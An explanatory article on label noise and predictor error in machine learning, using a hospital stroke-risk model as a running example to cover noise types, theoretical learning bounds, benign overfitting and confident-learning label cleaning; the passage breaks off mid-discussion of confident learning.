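# Label noise and predictor error: when cleaning the outcome labels is enough and when errors in the predictors need modelling

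## What are label noise and predictor error, and what do the two approaches do about them?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past cases with recorded outcomes and uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. Each past case has an outcome label (the recorded outcome) and a set of predictors (the input variables), and both can contain errors. Epidemiologists have long studied such errors as misclassification and measurement error, while machine-learning researchers usually call errors in the labels "label noise". Someone with a limited budget has to decide which errors to fix.

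### A hospital that predicts strokes

In *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms that comprehensively leverage and continuously learn*, Lee-St. John, Kanwar and colleagues (2024) built a model for Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. The model estimates the risk that an adult patient who has never had a stroke or heart attack will have one in the next 12 months. The team used the hospital's electronic records, covering 558,105 patients between April 2015 and September 2023, and did not clean the records by hand.

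The label is 1 if any of a short list of diagnosis codes from ICD-10 (the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases) enters the patient's record within 12 months, and 0 otherwise. Most of the predictors are also yes-or-no entries, showing whether a given diagnosis, procedure, medication or laboratory test appears in the record. An automatic statistical screen kept between 966 and 4,150 of more than 32,000 candidate predictors, depending on the month.

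Suppose a patient has a stroke while travelling, recovers in a hospital abroad, and nobody in Abu Dhabi records it. Her label is 0 when it should be 1. Patients who did not have a stroke can also be labelled 1 by mistake. McCormick, Bhole and colleagues (2015) point out in *Validity of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Stroke in Administrative Databases* that hospitals usually set up coding databases for billing, and the non-medical staff who tend to enter the codes may not record the treating physician's final diagnosis.

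Hospital codes miss many strokes. *Biases in detection of apparent “weekend effect” on outcome* reports that the Oxford Vascular Study found 2,373 strokes in a population of 92,728 people between 2002 and 2014. Doctors managed 826 of these in clinic or at home, where hospital codes could not record them. Another 195 happened during an admission for something else and were given the date of that admission, which matters when a label depends on a 12-month window. Of the 1,292 patients the local hospital admitted for acute stroke, coding identified 973.

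A label can also be wrong even when staff enter every code correctly. The Abu Dhabi list includes G45, the code for a transient ischaemic attack (a brief episode that McCormick and colleagues chose not to count as acute stroke). It leaves out I60 and I61, the codes for bleeding around and within the brain. A patient with a brain haemorrhage and no listed code therefore gets a 0, which is wrong if "stroke" means what a neurologist means by it.

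Predictor values can be wrong in much the same way. For example, a family doctor may diagnose a patient's diabetes, but the hospital may never record it. This design counts the absence of an entry as 0, so the error doesn't appear as a missing value. The reverse error also occurs, and it persists. Because the team carried each diagnosis forward from the month it first appeared, one mistaken diabetes code marks the patient as diabetic in every later month. *Sex-related disparities in the incidence and outcomes of hemorrhagic stroke* cites a Canadian study by Kokotailo and colleagues in which hospital codes for stroke risk factors such as diabetes and hypertension had a sensitivity of 81% to 91%, which means that 9 to 19 of every 100 patients with such a condition lacked its code.

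Shared error affects a predictor and the label together. For example, if a patient gets most of her care at another clinic, the hospital's record can miss both her diabetes, which is a predictor, and her later stroke, which is the label. Psychometricians call the effect of shared error common method variance. Coding habits can also cause it. *Potential application of item-response theory to interpretation of medical codes*, a study of family practices, found that differences between practices accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the use of one common stroke code. The study measured only stroke codes, but a practice that codes strokes generously may well code hypertension generously too.

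In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) treat imperfect measurement of both outcomes and inputs as typical of health data. They warn that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment.

### Kinds of label noise

Y is the true outcome and Y' is the recorded one. X is the true value of a predictor and W is the recorded one. Training uses only W and Y'. The hospital wants to know Y for its next patient, and it will have W, not X, for that patient too.

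Y is slightly idealised. In its place, studies usually use an expert's reading of the patient's full record, which *Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning for Identifying Incident Stroke* describes as time-consuming and still the gold standard. Experts do not always agree. In the UK Biobank study, two reviewers working independently agreed on whether the patient had had a stroke in 91% of cases, as *Accuracy of identifying incident stroke cases from linked health care data* reports.

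Label noise is any difference between Y' and Y. Researchers usually describe it with a transition matrix T, whose entries are flipping probabilities:

T_ij = P(Y' = j | Y = i)

Label noise can be described by the chance that a case of true class i carries the label j. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) set out the standard types of label noise in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*.

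Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With c classes, the matrix has 1 − τ on its diagonal and τ/(c − 1) everywhere else. For example, noise is symmetric if typing errors change 2% of "stroke" labels to "no stroke" and 2% of "no stroke" labels to "stroke".

Under class-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends on the true class. Jakubik and colleagues give the example of a donkey, which people are more likely to mislabel as a horse than as a car. Stroke codes also have class-dependent errors. In most of the studies that McCormick and colleagues reviewed, the broad group of codes for diseases of the brain's blood vessels had a sensitivity of at least 82% and a specificity of at least 95%. At those lower limits, the codes would miss 18% of true cases and wrongly label 5% of people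 without such a disease as cases.

Instance-dependent noise varies with the features of the individual case, even within one class. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that strokes in Florida were roughly twice as likely to go undetected in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. If a model's labels come from those diagnoses, strokes in Black patients are more likely to be mislabelled as 0, and a single transition matrix for the whole dataset cannot represent that difference.

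Flipping probabilities are calculated among patients with the same true outcome, so they can look very different from the percentage of recorded cases that are real, especially when the outcome is rare. If 14 of 1,000 patients have a stroke and the 82% and 95% from above apply, about 11 of the 14 are recorded as strokes, but so are about 49 of the 986 other patients. Fewer than one in five recorded strokes is then real. In practice, this percentage varies widely. At a Japanese hospital, *Validation of an algorithm that determines stroke diagnostic code accuracy* found acute disease behind roughly 20% of stroke codes in a cancer registry, while reviewers in UK Biobank confirmed 79%.

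### Kinds of predictor error

Predictor error is any difference between W and X. In the simplest case it is random:

W = X + U

Here U averages zero and is unrelated to X or Y. A single blood-pressure reading is a fair example because it falls a little above or below the patient's usual pressure for reasons unrelated to her health.

Systematic error shifts values in a consistent direction. A blood pressure cuff that reads 5 mmHg too high on everyone produces it. Lee-St. John and colleagues mention a billing practice that also produces it, in which staff code high blood fats into a record to help an insurance claim through. They warn about this practice for studies that use the diagnosis as the outcome. The resulting error would be label noise in those studies, but systematic predictor error in a study that used the diagnosis as a predictor.

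Error is differential when its size or direction depends on the outcome, so that P(W | X, Y) differs from P(W | X). The textbook example is an interview after the event, in which stroke survivors with damaged memories report their past medication less accurately than healthy people do. Recording predictors before the outcome prevents this form of differential error, but not every form. A patient with early warning symptoms may visit the hospital more often, which makes her hypertension more likely to be recorded than that of an equally hypertensive patient who stays well.

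The way a predictor is measured can also change over time, which is called measurement change. If the hospital replaces its cuffs, or insurers change what they pay for, W no longer means what it did in the training data. This can happen even when neither the old nor the new measurement is especially bad.

Even if every predictor value were correct, the predictors would still leave something unknown about the underlying causes. This is called structural uncertainty. For example, two patients with identical, accurate charts can differ in the state of their arteries.

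### What it means for predictions to be good

An error matters here only if it makes predictions worse, and predictions can be bad in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also known as the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Abu Dhabi model had an AUROC of 0.874 for patients seen in September 2022.

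Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% will have the event. The crudest check compares the average predicted risk with the observed event rate. In that September group of 45,293 patients, the mean predictions that Lee-St. John and colleagues report correspond to about 510 strokes and heart attacks, but about 620 were recorded. The model ranked patients well but predicted somewhat too little risk on average.

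A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk, for example, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a model that was well calibrated would then predict half the true risk. Which property matters depends on how the model is used. A clinic that has time to call in the 100 patients at highest risk needs a good ranking. A doctor who treats everyone above a 5% risk needs the predicted risks to be accurate around that threshold. Researchers often check only the ranking. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* cites a review of emergency-department models that found calibration was rarely reported.

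Both September figures compare predictions with Y', since nobody has Y. If the model gave a high risk to the woman who had her stroke abroad, that correct prediction counts against it.

### Data-centric and model-centric work

In most machine-learning courses, students get a fairly clean dataset and look for the best model for it. MIT CSAIL's course lecture *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* calls this model-centric AI. Data-centric AI instead tries to produce the best dataset for a given model.

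The contrast became popular in 2021, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng launched a campaign for data-centric AI. That August, Ng and colleagues ran a competition in which participants had to improve a model's performance by changing only its training data (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023, *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning*). Other researchers then created DataPerf, a set of benchmarks for tasks such as cleaning and debugging data.

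Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, defines data-centric AI as a workflow that holds the training procedure fixed and keeps revising the dataset. Raschka reports that many practitioners say they worked this way before anyone coined the term, and suspects that the term was meant to make a tedious and thankless job attractive again. The definition does not rule out working on the model afterwards. MIT CSAIL recommends doing both, first training a baseline model, then using it to improve the data, then trying other models on the improved data, and repeating the last two steps as needed. The reason to keep the two kinds of work separate is that, as Raschka notes, it is hard to tell which change helped when the data and the model change together.

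Some methods do not fit clearly into just one of the two approaches. Confident learning, a widely used way to find wrong labels, uses a trained model's predictions to decide which labels are probably wrong. Curriculum learning changes only the order of the training cases, but MIT CSAIL lists it as data-centric.

### Two choices under one name

Jakubik and colleagues sort methods for label noise into model-centric methods, which leave wrong labels in place and limit the harm, and data-centric methods, which find wrong labels and remove them. A model-centric method might, for instance, use a loss function (the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training) that wrong labels distort less. Their distinction concerns only labels, but the same choice arises with errors in predictors.

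| | Repair the data | Adapt the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Reread the charts of doubtful stroke cases; correct or drop the wrong labels | Use a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels |
| Predictors | Measure blood pressure again; import diagnoses from other hospitals | Build an account of how W departs from X into the fitting |

People confuse label noise with predictor error, and cleaning with modelling, because so much data-centric work is label cleaning. Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) say in *From Garbage to Gold* that, in data-centric AI, practitioners mainly clean labels. Yet Côté and colleagues, who reviewed 101 papers on data cleaning, treat cleaning features (another word for predictors) as separate from cleaning labels. The advice to "fix the data" therefore doesn't specify which data, and a team that has corrected all its labels may believe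 it has dealt with data quality even though it hasn't cleaned any predictors.

*From Garbage to Gold* also describes an option that fits none of the four cells, which is to choose a broad and well-assembled set of predictors and leave the errors in each one as they are. Together with label cleaning, this amounts to advice to clean only the labels.

Suppose the Abu Dhabi hospital took the advice. Physicians reread every chart, trace the strokes treated elsewhere and settle the definition, until Y' equals Y for every patient in the training data. The model still learns from W, with its missing diabetes codes and insurance-driven diagnoses, and still uses W to predict the next patient's outcome. Which prediction failures has the hospital ruled out, and which can errors in the predictors still cause?

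## When does a wrong label change what a model learns?

Before paying someone to reread charts and correct labels, a hospital would like to know whether its wrong labels do any harm. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. With enough data, a model can learn the right classifier even if a fifth of the labels are wrong at random. But a smaller number of errors concentrated in certain patients can leave the model wrong about those patients, no matter how much data it gets.

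### Two classes

Take all the patients who share one set of recorded predictor values, and let p be the share of them who really have a stroke within 12 months. Suppose coders miss a fraction a of the true strokes, and enter a stroke for a fraction b of the patients who had none. The share of these patients with Y' = 1 is then

p' = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

The term (1 − a)p represents the real strokes that coders caught, and b(1 − p) represents the false alarms. With unlimited data, a flexible model trained on Y' learns p' instead of p. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the formula also holds when a and b differ from case to case. They assume that a + b stays below 1. If a + b equals 1, then p' = b whatever the true risk is, so the labels carry no information about that risk.

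Suppose the noise is symmetric, with a = b = 0.2. Then p' = 0.6p + 0.2, so a true risk of 10% looks like 26% and a true risk of 90% looks like 74%. Every probability moves towards 50% but none crosses it. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome therefore makes the same predictions as before. The ranking of patients doesn't change either, although the probabilities are wrong.

If coders miss 40% of strokes and never record one that didn't happen, then a = 0.4 and b = 0, so p' = 0.6p. A patient's recorded risk then reaches 50% only if her true risk is at least 83%, and the classifier wrongly predicts "no stroke" for everyone whose true risk is between 50% and 83%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, because every risk is multiplied by 0.6. A clinic with time to call in 100 patients would call the same 100. But a doctor who means to treat everyone above a 5% risk would treat only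 those whose true risk is above 8.3%.

False positive labels do more damage when the outcome is rare. With the sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 95% used earlier for stroke codes, a patient with true risk p gets a predicted risk of p' = 0.77p + 0.05. A patient with no risk gets a prediction of 5%, so the same doctor would treat everybody. An average true risk of 1.4% would look like about 6%.

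Anyone who knew a and b could correct the probabilities by solving the formula for p, but estimating a and b from the recorded labels requires further assumptions.

Label noise can change the measured AUROC even when it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. In the earlier example, with those error rates and 14 true strokes per 1,000 patients, most of the patients recorded as having a stroke had none, and a good model would not tend to rank them highly. A model with a true AUROC of 0.87 would score only about 0.57 against the recorded labels. The hospital would probably reject the model, even though it ranked patients as well as before.

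### When the errors depend on the features

The ranking stayed the same in these examples because a and b were the same for everyone. In the Florida emergency departments described earlier, a was higher for Black patients. Suppose doctors miss 40% of strokes in Black patients and 20% in everyone else, with no false alarms. A Black patient with a true risk of 12% then has a recorded risk of 7.2%, while another patient with a true risk of 10% has a recorded risk of 8%. If the model can tell the two groups apart, from race or from variables correlated with it, it will rank the Black patient lower despite the higher true risk. More data of the same kind will only make the model repeat this mistake more consistently.

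The noise doesn't have to favour one class for this to happen. Suppose that, for any given patient, strokes and non-strokes have the same chance f of a wrong label, but f varies between patients. Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of t on the true risk then corresponds to a cut-off of

t + f(1 − 2t)

on the recorded one. At t = 0.5 the extra term vanishes, so the 50% classifier survives even though f varies. No other cut-off does. A patient with a true risk of 5% and f = 0.2 has a recorded risk of 23%, which puts her above a patient with a true risk of 20% and perfectly reliable labels.

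Some patterns of feature-dependent noise preserve the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove this when the flipping rates depend on the features only through a score that orders cases by true risk, when errors are most common near a risk of 50%, and when a − b doesn't grow as the risk rises. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which studies labels that are wrong because doctors did not test a patient, restates a version of the result. These conditions describe image labelling fairly well, since people mostly mislabel the hard images. They are harder to defend for hospital records, because whether a patient has her stroke abroad, or sees a doctor who orders a scan, may have little to do with her risk of stroke.

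The effects with unlimited data are as follows, as long as a + b stays below 1 for every case.

| Noise | Best classifier at a 50% cut-off | Ranking | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wrong; risks move towards 50% |
| Class-dependent, a ≠ b | Cut-off shifts | Unchanged | Wrong |
| Varies with features, same rate for both classes | Unchanged | Can change | Wrong |
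| Varies with features and class | Can change | Can change | Wrong |

### Relative signal strength

With more than two classes, a wrong label can also be any of several wrong classes. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much of the information needed to pick the right class is left in the noisy labels of each case. They call this the relative signal strength. Write p_j for the true probability of class j, given the features, and p'_j for the recorded one. The relative signal strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

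(max p' − p'_j) / (max p − p_j)

The numerator is the difference in probability between the most likely recorded label and class j, and the denominator is the difference between the most likely true label and class j. Zero divided by zero counts as infinity, so if the same class is most likely under both the true and recorded labels, it is excluded from the comparison.

In Zhu and colleagues' three-class example, the true class probabilities are 0, 1 and 0, and the recorded ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Class 2's lead over class 1 shrinks from 1 in the true probabilities to 0.3 in the recorded ones, a ratio of 0.3. Its lead over class 3 shrinks from 1 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.5. The signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. Class 2 is still the most probable class in the recorded labels, but by a much smaller margin. If the recorded probabilities were 0, 0 and 1 instead, the wrong class would be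 the most probable and the signal strength would be 0.

Signal strength doesn't account for distortions that leave the choice of class unchanged. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. Recorded probabilities of 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05 swap the two less likely classes. Recorded probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 are closer to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. But the first set has the higher signal strength (0.69 against 0.67) because it preserves slightly more of the most likely class's lead.

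With two classes, the formula for signal strength reduces to (p' − ½)/(p − ½), or 0 if that is negative. Symmetric noise of 20% gives every patient a signal strength of 0.6. If coders miss 40% of strokes, a patient with a true risk of 90% has a signal strength of 0.1, and patients with a true risk between 50% and 83% have a signal strength of 0.

Zhu and colleagues also work out when label noise leaves the best classifier's predictions unchanged for every case. If the features fully determine the true class, the correct label only has to remain more common than any other single label for each case. With ten classes, nearly 90% of the labels can then be wrong. In their simulations with symmetric noise, a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits held up until close to 90% of the labels were wrong, and accuracy on a two-class problem held up until close to 50% were wrong.

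If the features leave some doubt about the class, much less noise is enough to do harm. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a donkey and a 40% chance of showing a horse, and annotators call 45% of donkeys horses but never the reverse. The probability that the photograph is labelled a donkey is then 33%, and the probability that it is labelled a horse is 67%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only noise that is safe for every possible problem is noise that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes and leaves the correct label the most common. The amount of noise may vary from case to case.

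People's labelling errors are less regular than that, but they may still be fairly harmless. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs for which annotators got 40% of the labels wrong. They estimated the signal strength by comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on the noisy labels, and they conjecture that the signal strength is zero for at most about 4% of the images.

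### What no method can recover

In that remaining 4%, the noise has changed the most likely class. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give an example that shows why no algorithm is guaranteed to notice this and correct for it.

For example, a certain kind of patient might have a true stroke risk of 62.5% in one hospital, where coders miss a fifth of strokes. In a second hospital, the same kind of patient has a true risk of 37.5%, and coders record every stroke but also enter a false one for a fifth of the patients who had none. Both hospitals record a stroke for 50% of these patients. The best prediction is "stroke" in the first hospital and "no stroke" in the second, but the two sets of records look the same. An algorithm trained only on these records can do no better than guess, however many patients they include.

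Im and Grigas turn this into a lower bound. Let ρ be the largest value a + b can take for any case. For every method, there is some problem on which its error rate is on average at least ρ/16 above the best possible rate, however large the dataset. In the example above, ρ = 0.4, so the bound is 2.5 percentage points. The bound holds even if the true label is certain for some cases, a condition that is enough to make class-dependent noise learnable.

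They also show that ordinary training, with no allowance for noise, has an excess error of at most about 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. They conclude that ordinary training achieves the optimal rate, which is correct in that the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to ρ, but the upper bound is 48 times the lower one. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is about 120%, which is uninformative because a classifier's error cannot exceed 100%.

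Zhu and colleagues get much closer bounds by using the signal strength of each case instead of one worst-case number. Suppose the signal strength exceeds some value κ for all but a fraction ε of cases. With K classes and n training cases, the worst-case excess error of any method is at least

((K − 1)/K) · ε + a constant × (1/κ) · √(1/n)

The first term corresponds to random guessing on the low-signal cases, and no amount of data removes it. If ε is 10% and there are two classes, the term is 5 percentage points.

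The matching upper bound is for a method that ignores the noise completely. It picks, from some set of candidate classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels. Its excess error is at most

ε + a constant × (1/κ) · √(V/n)

up to logarithmic factors, where V measures how flexible the set of candidates is. The first terms differ slightly because the lower bound lets the method know which cases have a weak signal, and a real method doesn't know. With two classes that is a factor of two. In this worst-case sense, then, no method for handling noisy labels can do much better than ignoring the noise.

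### The price in data

Where the signal is weak but not zero, more data does help. The reason is easiest to see with symmetric noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, gives the relation between a classifier's true error rate R and its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels, when a fraction η of labels is wrong:

disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R

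With 20% of labels wrong, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, which is 0.6 times its original size. Random variation in these percentages shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so telling the two classifiers apart as reliably as before takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as much data.

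The bounds of Zhu and colleagues give the same factor. Their data term is proportional to 1/(κ√n), so keeping it constant requires 1/κ² times as many cases, and κ = 0.6 under this noise. For a 95% chance that a classifier chosen from 1,000 has a true error below 5%, the formula in Diochnos's survey requires about 8,500 cases with the noise set to zero and about 23,500 with 20% of labels wrong. With 40% wrong, the factor is 25. These are ratios between guarantees, so a particular dataset may need more or less.

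Experiments show the same steep rise in error as the share of flipped labels nears 50%. Menon and colleagues took images of the digits 6 and 7 and flipped labels at random, mostly for the images that were hardest to tell apart. They trained a simple least-squares classifier on these labels and tested it on correct ones. It classified 98.7% of images correctly with 16% of the training labels flipped, 94.5% with 30%, and 68.7% with 45%.

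Labels corrupted on purpose can be as easy to learn from as labels flipped at random. Diochnos considers an adversary who gets access to a random fraction of the cases and can flip their labels or leave them unchanged. If one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, picking the one with the fewest mistakes needs no more data than it would under random flips. But if the adversary can also replace the predictor values, no method can guarantee a true error below 5% once the adversary controls about 4.8% of the cases.

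### What the guarantees assume

The lower bounds apply to the worst problem in a large family. A particular hospital's problem may be easier, with a structure that a specialised method can use. So the result of Zhu and colleagues doesn't show that such methods are useless, and they note that on complex tasks these methods often beat ordinary neural network training by a wide margin.

Both pairs of bounds also measure success by 0/1 loss, which counts every wrong class as one mistake and ignores the predicted probabilities. This is a poor measure for a rare outcome. If the average risk of stroke is 1.4%, the classifier with the fewest mistakes predicts "no stroke" for nearly everyone, and label noise will seldom change that. Signal strength could be high for almost every patient in a hospital, and the model could still rank patients badly and give probabilities too unreliable to act on.

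The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the set of candidate classifiers contains the best one for the noisy labels, and that someone can find the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Diochnos shows that finding it can be computationally hard even for simple sets of rules, so in practice people minimise a smoother loss function instead, which can undo the guarantee. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who built a problem with purely symmetric noise where minimising any of a large class of standard loss functions produces a linear classifier that does about as badly as random guessing.

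Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, simulated data in which 90% of cases are positive and each class forms one bell-shaped cloud, as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, assumes. They then flipped labels symmetrically. With 30% flipped, 79% of the cases labelled negative are really positive, so the "negative" cloud is mostly positives and the assumption fails. Linear discriminant analysis showed no robustness to this noise. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, doesn't make that assumption. With 5,000 or more training cases, it came close to the best possible classifier at the same noise level.

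Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, make the general case against relying on raw noisy labels. They compare training on raw labels with training on labels that combine several noisy responses, as when a few people label each case. If the loss function is even slightly wrong for the problem, training on the raw labels can fail to reach the best classifier, while training on the combined labels still reaches it. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who avoid the problem by assuming that training directly minimises the number of mistakes over a suitable set of classifiers. But most real training is closer to the situation Cheng and Duchi describe.

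### Memorisation

The upper bound also guarantees nothing for a large neural network, because the network is so flexible that the √(V/n) term is too big. Such a network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones.

A kernel method predicts by comparing a new case with each training case and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by its own adjustable weight. With 10,000 training cases, it has 10,000 weights to match 10,000 labels, and for most common measures of similarity, some choice of weights will match any given set of labels. Large neural networks have even more adjustable numbers. When models match every training label, their training error is zero, so it cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

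For a long time the textbook view was that a model like this must predict badly. Sometimes it does. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a simple task where the answer depends heavily on the method. The label depends on one feature with eight values, the other 16 features are irrelevant, and on average 15% of the labels are wrong. Five methods all fit essentially every one of 4,096 training labels. Their error rates above the best possible were:

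| Method | Excess error |
| --- | --- |
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1% |

Nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar training case, so each wrong label spoils the predictions for every new case close to that training case. Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth method to avoid this. It stores all the training cases in a table and returns a case's stored label, right or wrong, if exactly the same case appears again. For any other case, it takes a majority vote among all the training cases with the same value of the useful feature, so the stored wrong labels hardly ever affect a new prediction.

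Benign overfitting means fitting wrong labels without much harm to new predictions. It also occurs in methods not designed for it. The best-understood example is linear regression with more predictors than cases, using the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Overfitting is benign there if a few directions in the data vary a lot and carry the signal, while a very large number of other directions vary only a little. The model learns the real pattern from the strong directions and fits each wrong label through many tiny adjustments along the weak ones. These adjustments barely affect the prediction for a new case, because it has little in common with the mislabelled case along the weak directions. Without many weak directions, the model has to fit the wrong labels by changing its weights on the strong ones, which makes new predictions worse.

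Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, work this out exactly for a family of kernel methods. In high dimensions, the kernel, which measures similarity between cases, splits into a shared part that can capture the general rule and a part that links each case only to itself. The model can use the second part to fit a wrong label without changing its predictions for other cases. Once training has run to the end, this part acts like the penalty in ridge regression, which shrinks a model's weights to reduce overfitting. If it is too small, the model overfits, and it is better to stop training early. If it is too large, the model keeps improving to the end but learns the rule less well than it could. At one value in between, training until the model fits every label, including the wrong ones, gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family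 at any stopping time.

They also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures mixed with 1,400 pictures of cars that carried random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks did not, and they performed best after they had fitted every random label. Putting the random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars gave the same pattern. The kernel theory shows that a model can fit random labels without getting worse, but doesn't explain how a deep network does so.

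Other theoretical work suggests the opposite. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network and finds that it first learns the real signal from the correctly labelled cases, then memorises the wrong labels and predicts worse. This fits what Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw in shallow networks, so network depth and size may explain why the results differ.

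Zhu and colleagues also found that a deep network trained from scratch on images with noisy labels lost accuracy as the noise increased, whereas a simple classifier built on features learned without those labels lost very little. This is compatible with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats and dogs result, because they compared earlier and later points in one training run, not clean labels with noisy ones. A network can perform best at the end of training and still do worse than it would have with correct labels.

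Overfitting may not be benign on hospital data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that nearly all results showing benign overfitting in neural networks require far more dimensions than data points. It studies the more usual case of a fixed number of dimensions, where overfitting does harm. The Abu Dhabi model had far fewer predictors than patients, with at most 4,150 predictors and more than half a million patients.

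A model whose overfitting is benign ends up close to the best classifier for the recorded label Y', which is also the best classifier for the true label Y only if the noise hasn't changed the most likely class. The noise in all the experiments above met this condition. If coders miss 40% of strokes, a model that has memorised every label without harming its other predictions will still predict "no stroke" for a patient with a true risk of 80%.

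## How are wrong labels found and corrected?

When noise has changed which class looks most likely, no training method reliably recovers, so someone has to repair the labels. Checking every label by hand is often impractical. Physicians in Abu Dhabi, for example, could hardly reread the charts of 558,105 patients. Label cleaning therefore usually starts with a program that ranks labels by how likely they are to be wrong. People then check as many of the most suspect labels as they have time for, or let the program correct or remove them.

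### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model trained on other cases. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assume that the noise is class-dependent and use these predictions to estimate how many cases of each true class carry each recorded label.

Suppose a hospital wants to check its stroke labels against the patients' discharge letters. It splits the letters into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts. The predictions have to be out-of-sample because a flexible model can memorise a wrong label in its training data and then give it a high probability. This example uses ten letters to keep the arithmetic short, but a real check would need far more.

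| Patient | Recorded label | Predicted probability of stroke | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stroke | 0.65 | Stroke |
| B | Stroke | 0.55 | Stroke |
| C | Stroke | 0.50 | Stroke |
| D | Stroke | 0.10 | No stroke |
| E | No stroke | 0.05 | No stroke |
| F | No stroke | 0.05 | No stroke |
| G | No stroke | 0.15 | No stroke |
| H | No stroke | 0.15 | No stroke |
| I | No stroke | 0.20 | Not counted |
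| J | No stroke | 0.48 | Stroke |

The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class among the cases recorded as belonging to it. For "stroke", the average over A to D is 0.45. For "no stroke", the average of 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.52 is 0.82. A case counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the class with the higher probability.

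Patient D's probability of "no stroke" is 0.90, so D counts as a patient without a stroke whose record wrongly shows one. Patient I reaches neither threshold and is not counted. Patient J's probability of stroke is only 0.48, but that is above the average for recorded strokes, which this model also gives fairly low probabilities, so J counts as having an unrecorded stroke. If the hospital had looked only for labels that differ from the more likely class, it would have missed J.

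The hospital then scales the counts so that each row adds up to the number of recorded labels of that kind. The count included only five of the six "no stroke" labels, so the hospital multiplies the counts in that row by 6/5.

| | Truly stroke | Truly no stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded stroke | 3 | 1 |
| Recorded no stroke | 1.2 | 4.8 |

By this estimate, 2.2 of the ten labels are wrong. Coders missed 1.2 of 4.2 strokes, or 29%, and entered a false stroke for 1 of the 5.8 patients who had none, or 17%. The hospital would need these two rates, a and b, to correct its predicted probabilities.

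The table gives the number of wrong labels of each kind, and the hospital uses a ranking to identify them. One of the rankings that Northcutt and colleagues tested uses the probability of the other class minus the probability of the recorded one. D scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and J scores 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04. Each has the highest score among the patients with the same recorded label, so the hospital drops both before the final training run. To make up for the dropped cases, it weights each remaining stroke case by 4.2/3 = 1.4 and each remaining case without a stroke by 5.8/4.8 = 1.2.

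Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every wrong label, without flagging any correct ones, even if every predicted probability is somewhat off. This requires each probability to stay on the correct side of its threshold and each recorded label to be more common in its own class than in any other.

The proof assumes an ideal model that gives the same probabilities to every case of the same true class. This is roughly possible with discharge letters, because a letter written after the event nearly settles whether the patient had a stroke, but it isn't possible with a 12-month forecast. If a patient with a 1% risk has a stroke, her label is correct, but a model that uses only her earlier records gives that label a probability of 1%, which puts it near the top of the list of suspected errors. If the hospital drops many patients like her, its final model will underestimate the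 risk of similar people.

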